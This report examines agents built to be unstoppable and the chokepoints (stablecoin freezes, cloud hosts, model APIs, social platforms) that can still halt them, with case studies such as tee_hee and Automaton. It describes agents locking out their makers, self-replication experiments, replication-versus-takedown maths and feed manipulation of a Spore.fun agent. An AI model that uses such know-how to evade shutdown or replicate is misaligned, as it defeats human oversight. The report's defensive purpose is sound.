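# Practical chokepoints for stopping AI agents designed to be unstoppable

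## What makes an agent hard to stop, and what it still depends on

An AI agent is a program that works towards a goal over many steps. It calls a language model, acts on the output by browsing websites, running code or making payments, and calls the model again with the results. Most agents have an operator, the person or organisation that runs the agent. The operator pays for the servers and holds the passwords, so they can usually stop the agent by closing an account.

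Since 2024 some developers have set out to build agents with no such off switch. These agents hold their own keys, pay their own bills and run on hardware or networks that no single party controls. In *Trustless Autonomy*, Hu, Liu and Rong (2025) interviewed founders, developers and experts and found that much of the attraction was political. Interviewees wanted agents that nobody could censor and that a community could own. There is also a commercial motive, because a platform can suspend an ordinary agent overnight. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Sovereign Agent* that developers can expect better long-term returns from agents that depend on no single platform.

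Such an agent still depends on other people to issue the money it spends, rent out the computers it runs on and publish its posts. Each of these services is a chokepoint, meaning a service that an agent needs and that its provider can refuse, suspend or freeze. Whether chokepoints can substitute for the missing off switch depends on details that vary considerably between providers.

No known agent is fully independent. Qu and colleagues acknowledged in April 2026 that none yet existed. In October, Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, still described full escape as hypothetical, although AI agents had by then broken out of their test environments and into other people's systems.

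### How an agent leaves its operator's control

A blockchain is a ledger that many independent computers maintain together. A wallet is software holding a private key, a secret number that authorises payments from one address on that ledger. According to *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026), whoever holds the key to a standard wallet has sole control of it, so such wallets are a poor fit for agents unless developers add spending caps and a way to revoke access in an emergency. Developers who want an agent to be unstoppable deliberately omit these controls.

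Marino and Juels (2025) point out in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* that a bank, or a government acting through it, can monitor an account, halt a payment or freeze the balance. The law also requires banks to know who their customers are. A cryptocurrency wallet has no bank between it and the ledger, so blocking a payment would require control of most of the computers that keep the ledger, which is hard to get. Addresses also carry no names, so a provider willing to act against an agent may not know which address the agent uses.

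An agent with its own wallet is still under its operator's control if the operator can copy the wallet's private key off the server. Developers therefore put the key in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a sealed part of a processor whose contents the machine's owner cannot read or alter. The agent's program starts inside the TEE and generates the key there, and the key never leaves. The processor then signs a statement, called a remote attestation, that particular code is running in the TEE. Anyone can compare that statement with the published code and check that the developer has kept no way in. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) describes the result as an agent whose deployer cannot extract its keys, inspect its state or sign in its place. The makers of tee_hee, an early agent they presented as running itself, relied on this arrangement.

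TEEs don't fully protect the secrets inside them. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri et al., 2026), a survey from the university-based Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts (IC3), explains that chip designers built today's server TEEs to withstand hostile software but gave up resistance to physical attack in exchange for speed. Someone with access to the hardware may therefore be able to extract the secrets. In one past case, a flaw known as the ÆPIC Leak, software alone could extract them. Everybody also has to trust the processor's maker, which can withdraw its trust in a chip and make that chip's attestations worthless.

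A TEE also doesn't stop the server's owner, who cannot read the key, from switching the machine off. If that machine held the only copy of the key, the agent loses its money too. An agent designed to be unstoppable therefore needs a way to restart elsewhere. If it can rent a second machine and move its code, memory and keys there, it no longer depends on the first.

Renting that machine used to require a customer with a name and a credit card. GPU marketplaces, networks where many independent hosts rent out computing power, usually take cryptocurrency instead. According to *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026), people and smart contracts (programs stored on a blockchain and run by all its nodes) can now buy computing power without an account. On the same terms, some services sell the use of open-weight models, whose developers have published the parameters so that anyone with the hardware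 can run them. Many agents, however, use a hosted model API, a language model that a company runs and customers reach over the internet with a revocable key. Hu and colleagues call this a kill switch held by the company, because banning the account stops the agent at once.

### What counts as unstoppable

Allen and colleagues define unstoppable autonomous agents as "autonomous agents that cannot be shut down", and add that such agents may have wallets, social media accounts and other tools. Someone might release one deliberately, or an agent built for ordinary customers might escape its sandbox and replicate.

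Allen and colleagues also warn that being able to earn and spend does not make an agent autonomous, although companies that sell wallets for agents often claim it does. They distinguish between autonomy as acting on one's own perception and learning, which modern agents already do to a substantial degree, and autonomy as resistance to tampering and shutdown, which they mostly lack. A wallet adds to neither, and the operator can still turn off the servers. It only automates payments, so that a person doesn't have to approve each one, and a conventional payment company could arrange the same.

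As a test to apply to real systems, "cannot be shut down" is too strict. Almost any software stops if enough parties cooperate. Qu and colleagues offer a definition with degrees. A self-sovereign agent, in their sense, funds and sustains its own operation without a human sponsor or operator, and it has four properties:

- **Operational independence**: it carries out tasks without real-time human oversight.
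- **Resource autonomy**: it acquires and spends enough money and computing power to keep going.
- **Persistence**: it can migrate or replicate, so that no single actor can easily shut it down.
- **Adaptive capability**: it changes its strategies and tools when its surroundings change.

They then describe four levels on the way there. A Level 1 agent may be very capable, but a sponsor pays for everything and revoking its credentials stops it. A Level 2 agent holds funds and covers its own costs, but it still runs on one host or behind one account that requires an identity, and closing that account disables it however much money it has. A Level 3 agent starts copies of itself on new machines, so shutting down one instance leaves the rest running. A Level 4 agent also changes its own code as platforms alter their rules, testing the changes it proposes and rolling back the ones that fail.

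In practice, the levels differ in how many parties have to act to stop an agent. One password holder can stop it at Level 1, and one hosting company can at Level 2. From Level 3 on, someone has to find every copy or something that all the copies share.

### Paying the bills

Qu and colleagues place the threshold of Level 2 at the point where expected revenue covers costs over some period, such as a week:

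E[R] ≥ C_op = C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

E[R] is expected revenue and C_op is total operating cost. The terms on the right are model calls, outside tools, rented computers and storage, blockchain transaction fees, and waste from failed attempts.

Qu and colleagues cite two figures that suggest how much an agent might have left after paying for its model. One developer reported that an agent had published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. The AI company MiniMax reports that its M2.5 model costs about a dollar an hour to run in certain configurations. At that price, an agent running around the clock would spend about $168 a week on its model and have about $32 left for everything else. The figures come from unrelated systems, so this is only an illustration. Agents' earning power is also rising. Qu and colleagues cite a 2025 result in which a leading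 agent succeeded at 2.5% of complete freelance projects, but models have improved a great deal since then. Agents such as Automaton have already had to cover their own running costs in practice.

The inequality means that a provider can hurt an agent without refusing to serve it. Higher prices, slower payouts or a smaller audience can each push an agent below break-even. Savings let an agent keep running at a loss, though. With $10,000 in hand and a weekly loss of $100, it can run for almost two years.

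Malware can avoid paying for computing power by stealing it. The newsletter Import AI (2026) described a prototype worm, built by researchers at the University of Toronto, the University of Cambridge and elsewhere, that runs open-weight models on the machines it has compromised. Such a program has no bills, so freezing a wallet or using another financial chokepoint would not affect it.

### Copying faster than removal

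The threshold for Level 3 is that new working copies appear faster than other parties remove old ones. Qu and colleagues write this as λ_spawn > λ_takedown.

Experiments in May 2026 showed that models could replicate onto outside machines, at least weakly defended ones, although Allen and colleagues stated that August that such replication remained beyond current models. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) gave models a test machine with one deliberate, easy flaw and no other defences. Claude Opus 4.6 installed a working copy of an open-weight model there in 81% of the runs in which it did not refuse, against 6% for Claude Opus 4, released nine months earlier. In another test, a smaller open-weight model copied itself through a chain of machines on three continents in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first instruction.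 Each copy ran independently, so a defender would have had to disable them all.

Agents may not need data centres either. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic, estimates that small models could be months away from replicating across cheap household devices, where there is "no centralized point to shut off". A fairly small model got itself running on eight of the nine types of hardware tested. Zhou and Freeman expect such a replicator to be slow, with its numbers doubling over days. Anthropic ran simplified tests with some security steps removed, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026), so replicating on real devices would presumably be harder.

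Winning the race on average does not guarantee survival. As an illustration, take a simple birth-death model, in which each copy independently produces new copies at a rate of 0.25 a day and defenders remove each copy at a rate of 0.20 a day. The spawn rate exceeds the takedown rate, so Qu and colleagues' condition holds. Now start with one copy and let q be the probability that its whole line eventually dies out. The next event is a removal with probability 0.20/0.45, which ends the line. Otherwise the copy reproduces, and both resulting lines have to die out, which happens with probability q². So

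q = 0.20/0.45 + (0.25/0.45) × q²

and the solution that applies is q = 0.20/0.25 = 0.80. Four times in five, the line disappears even though it was growing on average, because a few early removals were enough. With ten copies alive the probability falls to 0.8^10, or about 11%. Early action is therefore worth far more than late action. If defenders can raise the removal rate to 0.25 a day, every line dies out sooner or later.

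The model treats each removal as a separate event. Real takedowns may hit many copies at once, because the copies share a wallet, a hosting company or an AI model provider. A single refusal of service could then end a line of copies that looked established.

Qu and colleagues argue that cloud companies, platforms and governments cannot prevent self-sovereign agents, because central control "affects prevalence, not existence." An agent can spread its execution over several providers and jurisdictions, and a wallet frees it from depending on any one institution. They are probably right about the class of such agents, since somebody can always launch another. The claim is much less clear for any particular agent. Pressure that makes agents rarer works by raising the takedown rate or lowering the spawn rate, and past a certain point it ends the existing lines of agents. A regulator or a victim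 usually wants to stop one agent, so it matters little to them that a different one could survive somewhere else.

### The dependency stack

An agent's dependency stack is the full list of outside services it needs to keep running and acting. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* describes responsibility for such agents as spread across model providers, TEE makers, computing networks and token holders. Many of the providers in the stack can still withdraw what they supply, so the paper's claim that none of these parties can stop the agent is too strong, though it is fair to say that none can see inside the sealed processor.

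| Layer | What it supplies | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Tokens to hold and spend | The company that issues the token |
| Off-ramp | Ordinary money in exchange for cryptocurrency | Exchanges |
| Language model | The agent's decisions | The company behind a hosted model API |
| Computing power | Machines to run on | Cloud companies, hosts on GPU marketplaces |
| Blockchain access | Relay of the agent's requests to the ledger | RPC providers, the companies that do the relaying |
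| Audience | Customers, followers, buyers of its tokens | Social media platforms |
| Address | A place where people can find it | Domain registrars, web hosts, and gateways (web servers that let browsers reach content on decentralised networks) |

Few agents need every layer. An agent that only trades tokens has little need for an audience, and one that runs an open-weight model on rented machines does not rely on a model company's service.

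An agent's money is easier to cut off than the description of wallets suggests. Most cryptocurrencies swing too much in price to be convenient for paying bills, so agent payment systems rely overwhelmingly on stablecoins, as Allen and colleagues report. A stablecoin is a blockchain token meant to hold the value of a currency, usually the US dollar. A few companies, chiefly Circle and Tether, issue most stablecoins, and they can freeze an address by adding an entry to the token's contract that stops the address from sending or receiving the token. The issuer can therefore make the stablecoins in an agent's wallet unusable, even though nobody can close the wallet itself. An agent can avoid such freezes by holding a currency without an issuer, such as bitcoin, but it is then exposed to price swings. Marino and Juels observe that stablecoins remain popular with money launderers, which suggests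 that freezes miss a good deal of illicit money.

Identity checks restrict access to several of the layers an agent depends on. RepliBench, built in 2025 by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, tests whether an agent can get what it needs to replicate: resources, a copy of the model's weights, computing power, and a way to persist there. Its tasks, as listed by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), include opening a cloud account that requires email and text-message verification and passing a mock version of the identity check that financial firms use. Models at the time could do many of the separate tasks but had particular trouble with identity verification, which helps explain the appeal of services that don't require it.

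An agent that depends on many services is easier to stop, but backup providers can remove much of that protection. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent needs five services, and that each provider has a 30% chance of cutting it off, independently of the others. The agent survives only if all five keep serving it, which has probability 0.7^5, or about 17%. The chance that at least one stops it is therefore about 83%, even though no single provider is likely to. If the agent has a second provider for each service, it loses a service only when both refuse, which has probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The chance of stopping the agent then falls by more than half, to 1 − 0.91^5, or about 38%.

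The assumption that providers act independently is doubtful, and it can make the estimated chance of stopping an agent too high or too low. One court order, sanctions listing or burst of bad publicity may lead several providers to act at once. If all five services in the example acted together or not at all, the chance of stopping an agent without substitutes would be 30% rather than 83%. But if the two providers of each service always acted alike, while the five services stayed independent of one another, the spare providers would not help the agent and the chance would return to 83%. This may well be the case for two exchanges under the same law, or for two web services that turn out to rent from the same cloud company.

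The 30% was invented, and real figures have to come from cases in which somebody used a chokepoint or could have. Five questions bring out what matters in each case:

1. **Who holds the switch?** It may be a single company, a committee, a scattered group of hosts, or nobody.
2. **What makes them use it?** Some providers act on their own rules, others only on a court order, and a provider that earns fees from the agent has a reason to wait.
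3. **How long does it take?** A thief can move funds in minutes, and a replicating agent can outgrow a response that takes weeks.
4. **What substitutes remain?** A refusal that sends the agent to a competitor has cost it some time and perhaps some money.
5. **Who else is hit?** Providers hesitate to use a switch that also cuts off thousands of ordinary customers.

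## tee_hee and other agents said to run themselves: what they actually ran on

The best documented attempt to lock developers out of their own agent is tee_hee, which began posting on X on 29 October 2024. Members of the AI company Nous Research built it with Teleport, a project of the blockchain research organisation Flashbots. They wanted to settle the doubt over whether a person is writing the posts on any supposed AI account. A developer who holds the password can write, edit or delete posts unnoticed, and, as Nous Research points out, nobody can check a developer's promise to forget it.

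### How tee_hee's makers locked themselves out

The wallet was the easy part. tee_hee's program generated its key for the Ethereum blockchain inside the TEE. The X account was harder, because the password was only one of several ways in. A developer could also have used a reset email, a linked phone number, a connected app or a browser that was still logged in. The program closed these off in stages:

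1. The developers gave the program the address and password of an email account at Cock.li, a service that allows accounts with no recovery option. The program checked that this one had none and replaced the password with one generated inside the TEE.
2. It logged in to X through a browser running in the TEE, changed that password as well, and made the locked mailbox the account's contact address.
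3. It removed any phone number and connected apps, and ended all existing sessions.
4. It obtained an access token, a revocable pass that lets software use an account. From then on it posted every 30 minutes.

The processor signed an attestation immediately after the password change. The attestation contained the name of the X account, the state of the hardware, and a hash of the virtual machine's software, which is a short fingerprint that changes if any of the software changes. According to Nous Research, the program could include the account name only after taking over the account, so the name was evidence of the takeover. An outsider still had to read the published code to learn what the program did with the account afterwards.

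Phala's *truth of AI Agent* explains how to carry out the check. Phala, whose Dstack framework ran tee_hee's virtual machine, admits two gaps. Outsiders could not yet rebuild the base software from source and get an exact match, so they had to inspect the finished version. The configuration file also contained API keys, so the developers could not publish it. Phala instead used a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it, to show that the hidden file named the right program. Phala also writes that even an attacker with physical access to the hardware could not tamper with the agent, which is too strong a claim for today's server TEEs.

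The lockout was designed to end seven days after launch, when the program would print the account credentials to a log so that an administrator could recover the account or hand it to another AI. From about 5 November, the attestation was therefore no longer evidence that only the program could post.

### What tee_hee still needed

The TEE kept out tee_hee's makers but didn't protect it from the companies whose services it used. X could suspend the account or revoke the token. Cock.li could close the mailbox, and because X sends password resets to the contact address, someone running the mail service might have been able to seize the X account. Nous Research had considered running a mail server inside the TEE, which would have removed the dependence on Cock.li, but chose an existing service.

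The language model also ran outside the TEE. tee_hee sent its requests to OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to many models, and Nous Research acknowledged that it was trusting OpenRouter to run them faithfully. OpenRouter could have refused the requests or returned text from somewhere else, and the attestation would have looked the same. Somebody outside the TEE must also have had the API keys in the configuration file before launch. If the OpenRouter key was among them, as seems likely, the holder of that account could have stopped tee_hee's model calls by cancelling the key.

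tee_hee ran on one computer. Its administrators had no remote login and could not inspect or influence the program, but they could stop it. As Nous Research wrote, "we can simply pull the power plug on the single machine that runs it". There is also no sign that tee_hee paid its own bills, so it was a Level 1 agent on the scale that Qu and colleagues propose, although its passwords were unusually well protected.

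About an hour and a half after tee_hee's first post, somebody created a token called $TEE. Phala says its notional total value reached $45 million. Nous Research denied any connection, and Phala argues that the attestation makes it easy to verify that there was none. But the attestation supports only the claim that the program in the TEE did not create the token. A developer could have created it with an ordinary wallet and left no trace in the attestation. Whoever created it, shutting tee_hee down would not have removed the token or returned anyone's money.

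Nobody appears to have published an account of how tee_hee ended. Ecosyste.ms (2024), an index of open-source software, shows that tee_hee's code repository appeared on launch day and last changed on 7 November, two days after the credentials were due to be released. The index's snapshot is also from 7 November, so the repository may have changed since.

### The same stack for four other agents

Truth Terminal, an account created by the artist Andy Ayrey, came first. It drew a large following in 2024 with absurd and provocative posts, and the investor Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in bitcoin. Fans then launched a memecoin, a token whose price depends on jokes and attention, and it was briefly worth $1 billion. Hu and colleagues describe Truth Terminal as managing its X account and wallet independently. Nous Research says instead that people copied out the posts or managed the credentials,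 and that Ayrey held both the X account and the private key.

Nous Research was promoting a rival design, but its account is more plausible. Hu and colleagues themselves report that Ayrey considered setting up a charitable trust to hold the agent's assets, with trustees to guide it. He probably couldn't have arranged that without control of the assets.

Freysa is another agent presented as the sole holder of its key. The code in 0xfreysa's *nitriding-agent* repository runs in a Nitro enclave, Amazon's version of a TEE, and generates the key when it starts. Amazon signs the attestation, so outsiders who check the code must trust Amazon, which can also switch off the machine. The repository does not show that the public Freysa agent ran on this code.

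Spore.fun, launched in 2024, goes further towards independence. Its agents run on Phala's TEE cloud, and each issues a token on the Solana blockchain to pay for its own running. Successful agents produce successors. A developer told Hu and colleagues that the team had added a kill switch, which stopped the server from running an agent if the total value of its token fell for two weeks. This made token buyers a chokepoint, since an agent could be shut down if they lost interest. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* nevertheless cites Spore.fun as proof that agents beyond anyone's control are no longer hypothetical.

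Outsiders could also interfere with a Spore.fun agent without access to its server. The same developer described attackers who filled an agent's X feed with posts about "Betty's token" until the agent treated the token as its own.

Many other agents use ElizaOS, a free framework for building agents, or Virtuals, a launchpad where developers create agents and sell tokens tied to them. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (Yu, Zhao and Sui, 2026) examines both. A developer using ElizaOS picks the language model and adds optional plugins, including any for trading. On Virtuals, where more than 17,000 agents had launched by September 2025, each agent gets a token that serves as both its identity and its wallet. The table uses ai16z, the trading agent that first made ElizaOS popular, as an example of an ElizaOS agent.

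D marks a detail that published code, an attestation or a public record supports. C marks one based only on someone's statement. The last column is mostly inference from the other columns.

| Agent | Model | Host | Wallet | Social account | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tee_hee | Models reached through OpenRouter (D) | Server with an Intel TEE (D), the only one (C) | Key generated in the TEE (D) | X account, makers locked out for seven days (D) | Its makers, OpenRouter; X for its posts |
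| Truth Terminal | Not stated | Not stated | Its own (C), though its creator reportedly held the key (C) | X account, reportedly run with human help (C) | Ayrey; X for its posts |
| Freysa | Not stated | Amazon Nitro enclave (C) | Key generated in the enclave (C) | Not stated | Amazon, the customer renting the machine |
| Spore.fun agents | Language model, type not stated | Phala's TEE cloud (C) | Each agent's own, on Solana (C) | X accounts (C) | The developers' kill switch (C), Phala |
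| ai16z | Developers' choice (D) | Not stated | Public treasury address (D), signer unknown | X account, which X later suspended (D) | Whoever runs its server |

Each of these agents probably had at least one party able to stop it outright. The evidence is strongest for tee_hee, whose makers published the most and were the most open about being able to unplug it. This report has no record even of who hosted Truth Terminal and ai16z, so anyone wanting to stop them through their computing supplier would first have had to identify that supplier.

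### Who initiates an agent's trades

Yu and colleagues investigated how many agents said to invest money by themselves actually do. They began with about 1,900 AI-tagged projects whose tokens had traded between October 2024 and November 2025, and added a list of venture-funded companies. Most of these projects supplied infrastructure such as computing power or data. The researchers kept the 1,035 projects that worked in decentralised finance (trading and lending through smart contracts), had investment as their main purpose, and presented themselves as using AI.

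They then excluded trading bots that people run for themselves and picked ten projects by hand. They favoured large ones, but also wanted a range of strategies, funding sources and degrees of openness about trades.

Only three of the ten traded with pooled funds: ai16z, Axelrod (a Virtuals agent) and Alpha Arena, a live contest in which language models trade with the organisers' money. Two more put users' money into passive strategies such as lending. The other five gave advice or simulated trades. One of those, TrueNorth, could trade through a user's wallet, but only with the user's approval.

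Yu and colleagues chose the ten to cover different strategies, which partly determined how many were traders, so three in ten is not an estimate for the whole market. Their interviews are better evidence that autonomous trading was rare. The ElizaOS team told them that "LLMs cannot trade well" without human insight, and the Virtuals team said most agents on its platform were basic API integrations. Both teams had a commercial reason to say the opposite. But models have improved greatly since the study period, so the limits the teams described may no longer hold.

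Four of the ten projects had public blockchain addresses, so anyone could see their trades, but Yu and colleagues could not tell whether a program or a person had initiated them. A blockchain accepts any transaction with a valid signature from the right key, and the signature is the same whether the agent's software signed or a developer did it by hand. ElizaOS developers also don't have to publish an agent's plugin settings, so outsiders may not know whether the agent could trade at all.

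Someone trying to stop an agent can learn from a public address where to aim a freeze, but not whether there is a person behind the agent who could be told to stop. Yu and colleagues suggest that developers use TEEs, or signed logs that connect each decision to a trade. tee_hee offered something similar for its posts. Investigators still need to read the code with either remedy, because a program that takes orders from its developer can produce a valid attestation.

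A stablecoin issuer may also be unable to cut off some agents' money. In the study, Yu and colleagues list the three largest holdings of ten ElizaOS and Virtuals agents, and only three agents have a dollar stablecoin on that list. The others mostly held a blockchain's own currency and small, speculative tokens. A freeze would probably have missed most of their savings, although it could still have interfered with payments to suppliers who wanted stablecoins.

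Those savings were also fragile. The funds that ai16z managed fell from a peak of about $23 million to about $139,000 by the end of November 2025, through falling prices, withdrawals or both. The agents' own tokens lost an average of 93% of their peak value. An agent that pays its bills by selling its own token needs people to keep buying the token, so suspending the agent's social media account may also cut its income.

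### An agent whose rules nobody can change

Every agent described so far left somebody in control of ordinary software or accounts. Suzuki (2026), in *Internalising the Identity Primitive*, moved more of the control onto a blockchain. The agent is a neural network with 416 weights, far too small to be a language model. It runs on a test version of Solana, where the currency has no value.

Suzuki's design ties the agent's network to its private key by the formula

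W = HKDF(sk, tag)

where W is the set of weights, sk is the private key, tag is a fixed label and HKDF is a standard function that turns a secret into random-looking numbers. When the agent is created, Solana stores a hash of W. At every step after that, a computer outside the blockchain runs the network and produces a zero-knowledge proof that it used the committed weights. The agent's key must sign the step as well. Solana's nodes reject the step if either check fails, so nobody can quietly replace the network with another one.

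A Solana program normally has an upgrade authority, a key whose holder can replace the code. On 2 August 2026 Suzuki irreversibly removed it from the agent's programs, and now nobody can change the rules, including Suzuki. Even so, the agent continues to run only under four conditions:

1. **The blockchain works.** Solana has to keep producing blocks.
2. **The agent has money.** Its account has to stay above 0.01 SOL, Solana's currency.
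3. **A computer produces the proofs.** The operator runs this computer and pays the transaction fees.
4. **A designated key signs the agent's input at each step.** The operator holds this key too.

The operator can therefore halt the agent at any time by stopping the proof software or withholding the signature. Suzuki's longest timed run lasted 2.36 days, and the operator's side had to resume it twice.

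Running out of money is a much weaker shutdown mechanism. Over 168 steps, the program deducted 0.00001 SOL per step, reducing the account from 0.012 to 0.01032 SOL. That left the agent 32 more steps before the rules would stop it. Suzuki confirmed on a disposable agent that the blockchain rejects a step when the balance is too low. But no key can withdraw the balance to stop the agent sooner, and anyone can top it up. According to *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, a bankrupt blockchain agent can start again even decades later if someone pays.

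Suzuki also describes how future versions could remove the remaining controls. An agent that earned and spent its own money would no longer need a funder. Putting the key in a TEE, or splitting it among several machines, would weaken the operator's control over the proofs. A committee could replace the single key that signs the inputs, and the agent could derive new keys for offspring. Each change has a reasonable purpose. Together they would produce a self-funding, replicating agent that no single operator could halt, although it would still depend on Solana.

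The TEE alone would achieve less than this implies, because the operator could still cut the power. Splitting the work among machines with different owners would do more. Suzuki wants a way for a committee to vote to pause an agent, and wants it in place before anyone builds an agent that both earns money and replicates. The order matters because nobody can add a pause to the same programs once the developer has given up the authority to upgrade them.

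### Why developers give up control

Hu and colleagues interviewed eight people with experience of deploying such agents and analysed eight recorded talks. Besides the political motives, they found that many developers gave up control to be trusted with money. Buyers of a new token worry that its creator will sell a large holding and disappear. One interviewee said that if the agent holds the keys, "it won't be dumped". Another argued that people could safely deposit money with an agent only if it ran in a TEE and could prove each decision.

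A third interviewee trusted agents in the belief that AIs would not trick people as humans do. That is a poor reason, because Hu and colleagues list deception among the known faults of language models. A TEE can show that a program is running unaltered, but it does not stop the program from making bad decisions.

The interviews also suggest that some developers may want to give up control of their agents for legal reasons. One developer's team had not launched the coin associated with its agent, but the developer thought the team was still legally responsible because it controlled whether the agent kept running. If the developer is right, giving up control might reduce a team's liability, though a court might still hold the team responsible for releasing the agent.

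Several interviewees doubted that the agents were very independent. One noted that neither the models nor the logic connecting them was on a blockchain. Another said that most agents "collapse when you cut off data feeds or API access". Allen and colleagues say that paying over a blockchain may give more autonomy than paying through a central institution, but that this modest advantage is not specific to AI agents.

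But an agent can be beyond its maker's control long before it is independent of everyone else. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* argues that monitoring, incident response and liability all assume that a responsible person can be found. When that person is gone, control passes to outsiders such as stablecoin issuers and the websites through which people reach a blockchain service. The paper is speculative design about agents whose owners die, and it offers no measurements. Its argument applies equally to a maker who deliberately gives up the keys.

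The maker's loss of control is serious because a maker with the passwords can delete a libellous post, return a mistaken payment or correct a bad instruction while leaving the rest of the agent running. For tee_hee's first week, its makers could do none of these things through its accounts and could only stop the machine. Outside providers are usually in a similar position, and they also have to work out which customer is the agent. Partial independence can therefore leave people to choose between tolerating the agent and cutting it off, even over a small problem that the maker might have fixed in minutes.

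Developers can keep partial control over an agent. tee_hee's credentials came back after a week by design, and Spore.fun's developers wrote a shutdown rule in advance. One interviewee's company lets a single key, a group of keyholders or a community vote govern changes to an agent in a TEE. Arrangements like these let somebody intervene while still preventing one developer from secretly taking the money. They do less to reassure outsiders that a shutdown is final. Another interviewee, a developer at a decentralised cloud company, said it was technically very difficult to prove that an agent had stopped for good.

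## Automaton and OpenLife: agents that had to pay for their own running

tee_hee controlled its own accounts for a week, but somebody else paid for its server. Two projects in 2026 made agents responsible for the bills as well. Automaton was an open-source release with a paid cloud service behind it, and OpenLife was an experiment by researchers in Japan. Both designs called for an agent to stop when its money ran out. If most agents cannot earn enough, poverty might do the work of the missing off switch.

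### How an automaton pays its way

Sigil Wen, the founder of Conway Research, announced Automaton on 17 February 2026, calling it the first AI to earn its own existence. According to the code and documentation in Conway Research's *Automaton*, a person installs the program and gives it a name and a first instruction. The program then generates an Ethereum wallet and logs in to Conway's services by signing a message with the wallet's key, so it needs no email address or password.

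From then on it runs in a loop. At each turn the language model receives the agent's identity, its remaining credit and a record of what has happened so far. The model chooses an action, such as running code, registering a domain or making a payment, and gets the result back. Between turns, a timer checks the balance, which determines how the agent runs:

| Credit | What the agent does |
|---|---|
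| Normal | Uses a leading model and wakes often |
| Low | Switches to a cheaper model, wakes less often and drops non-essential tasks |
| Critical | Calls the model as little as possible and looks for any source of income |
| Zero | Stops |

An automaton with spare money can copy itself by renting another virtual machine, funding a new wallet for the copy and writing the copy's first instruction. The copy then has to earn its own income. An automaton can also edit its own code, except for some protected files, including a short "constitution" that forbids harming people even when the agent would otherwise run out of money.

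Automatons pay in stablecoins, chiefly USDC, which Circle issues, on Base, a low-cost blockchain that the exchange Coinbase launched. They use a payment standard called x402, named after a status code, "402 Payment Required", that the web's designers reserved decades ago and hardly anyone used. Coinbase started x402, and the Linux Foundation now looks after it, according to Splunk's *The Agent Economy*. A purchase takes four steps:

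1. The agent asks a web server for something, such as an hour of computing time.
2. The server replies with code 402, a price, a currency, a blockchain and an address to pay.
3. The agent pays from its wallet and repeats the request with proof of payment.
4. A company called a facilitator verifies the payment, and the server delivers. Base's *Accepting payments* describes this last step for sellers.

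The seller doesn't need to know who the buyer is. Browser Use, which rents out web browsers for agents to control, tells customers in its guide *x402 (pay-per-request)* that "Your wallet is your identity."

### One company behind every automaton

Conway Research advertises Automaton as needing no human operator. The agent's own code is open, but according to OKX's *Conway's "Autonomous AI" Experiment*, the services that keep it running are closed and belong to Conway. Conway Cloud rents out the virtual machines, registers the domains and relays messages between agents. It also passes the agents' requests to the model companies, using keys that Conway holds.

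Conway could therefore stop an automaton by refusing to provide almost any of these services. A model company could also cancel Conway's key, and every automaton using that company's models would have to switch to another model or stop. An automaton with many copies looks like a Level 3 agent on Qu and colleagues' scale, but one company can shut them all down if the copies stay in its cloud.

Conway also keeps the agents' accounts. An automaton runs only while it has credit with Conway, which it buys with USDC from its wallet. Circle could freeze the USDC, but the automaton would still run until it had used up the credit it had already bought. Conway could cancel that credit immediately.

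The wallet is also less private than tee_hee's was. The documentation mentions no TEE, so Conway could presumably read the key of any automaton on its machines, and a creator who runs the program at home could copy the key. Each automaton also registers its wallet address in a public directory on Base, so investigators don't have to work out which address belongs to the agent.

Other companies sell similar services. Singularity Cloud's *x402 Compute* offers servers in exchange for stablecoins on several blockchains, but the servers come from Vultr and DigitalOcean, conventional cloud companies with their own rules about customers. An automaton can in principle rewrite its code to use a different supplier, but it remains exposed to Circle if it still pays in USDC.

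Wen says the open code makes the agents safer because the community can watch how they develop. Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin objected that such agents lengthen the feedback loop between humans and AI (Christopher, 2026, *Autonomy vs. Guardrails*). In practice, the strongest safeguard was the closed part of the system, Conway Cloud, which could turn off agents whose creators had lost interest in them.

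### How many automatons ran

The only public count comes from Wen. Two days after the launch, he said that thousands of automatons were checking the code repository for new versions, according to TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), a summary of an interview. A program can check for updates without having any customers, so this count is weak evidence of how many were earning enough to cover their running costs. Wen was vague about which ways of earning worked, saying that successful agents had no reason to advertise their methods.

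Wen said he loaded server credit $1,000 at a time, that agents used it up within minutes, and that he reached the limit on his own credit cards. At least some of the first automatons therefore ran on their founder's money. The first one had 42.17 USDC in its wallet, according to Blockworks' *Thursday links*.

In *Surviving as an AI Agent*, Tiphis posted a more detailed report signed by an automaton called Fortune Cat, which had run on Conway Cloud for more than 230 hours and had $7.61 of credit left. It switched to low-cost operation when its credit fell below $1 and sent distress signals below 10 cents. It had started 371 copies, all of which had stopped.

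Many of the copies were never going to last, because Fortune Cat used them as temporary workers on tasks of up to four hours. But the post also attributes failures to network faults and too little starting money. It lists several "viable" ways to earn without reporting any income from them, and ends by asking for tips. The copying evidently worked, but there is no sign that any copy ever supported itself.

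Conway Research does not appear to have published how many automatons covered their costs or how long they ran. Most public accounts of Conway Cloud date from its first weeks, when Christopher noted that nobody had verified whether it could work at scale. It is unclear whether the service still operates.

Payment data doesn't settle the question either. Sellers have received hundreds of millions of x402 payments, but Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined those on Base in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* and concluded that the total cannot measure adoption. The facilitator covers the transaction fee, so anyone can pay themselves repeatedly at almost no cost, and the blockchain does not record who controls either side of a payment. People nevertheless often cite the total as proof that agents already have an economy.

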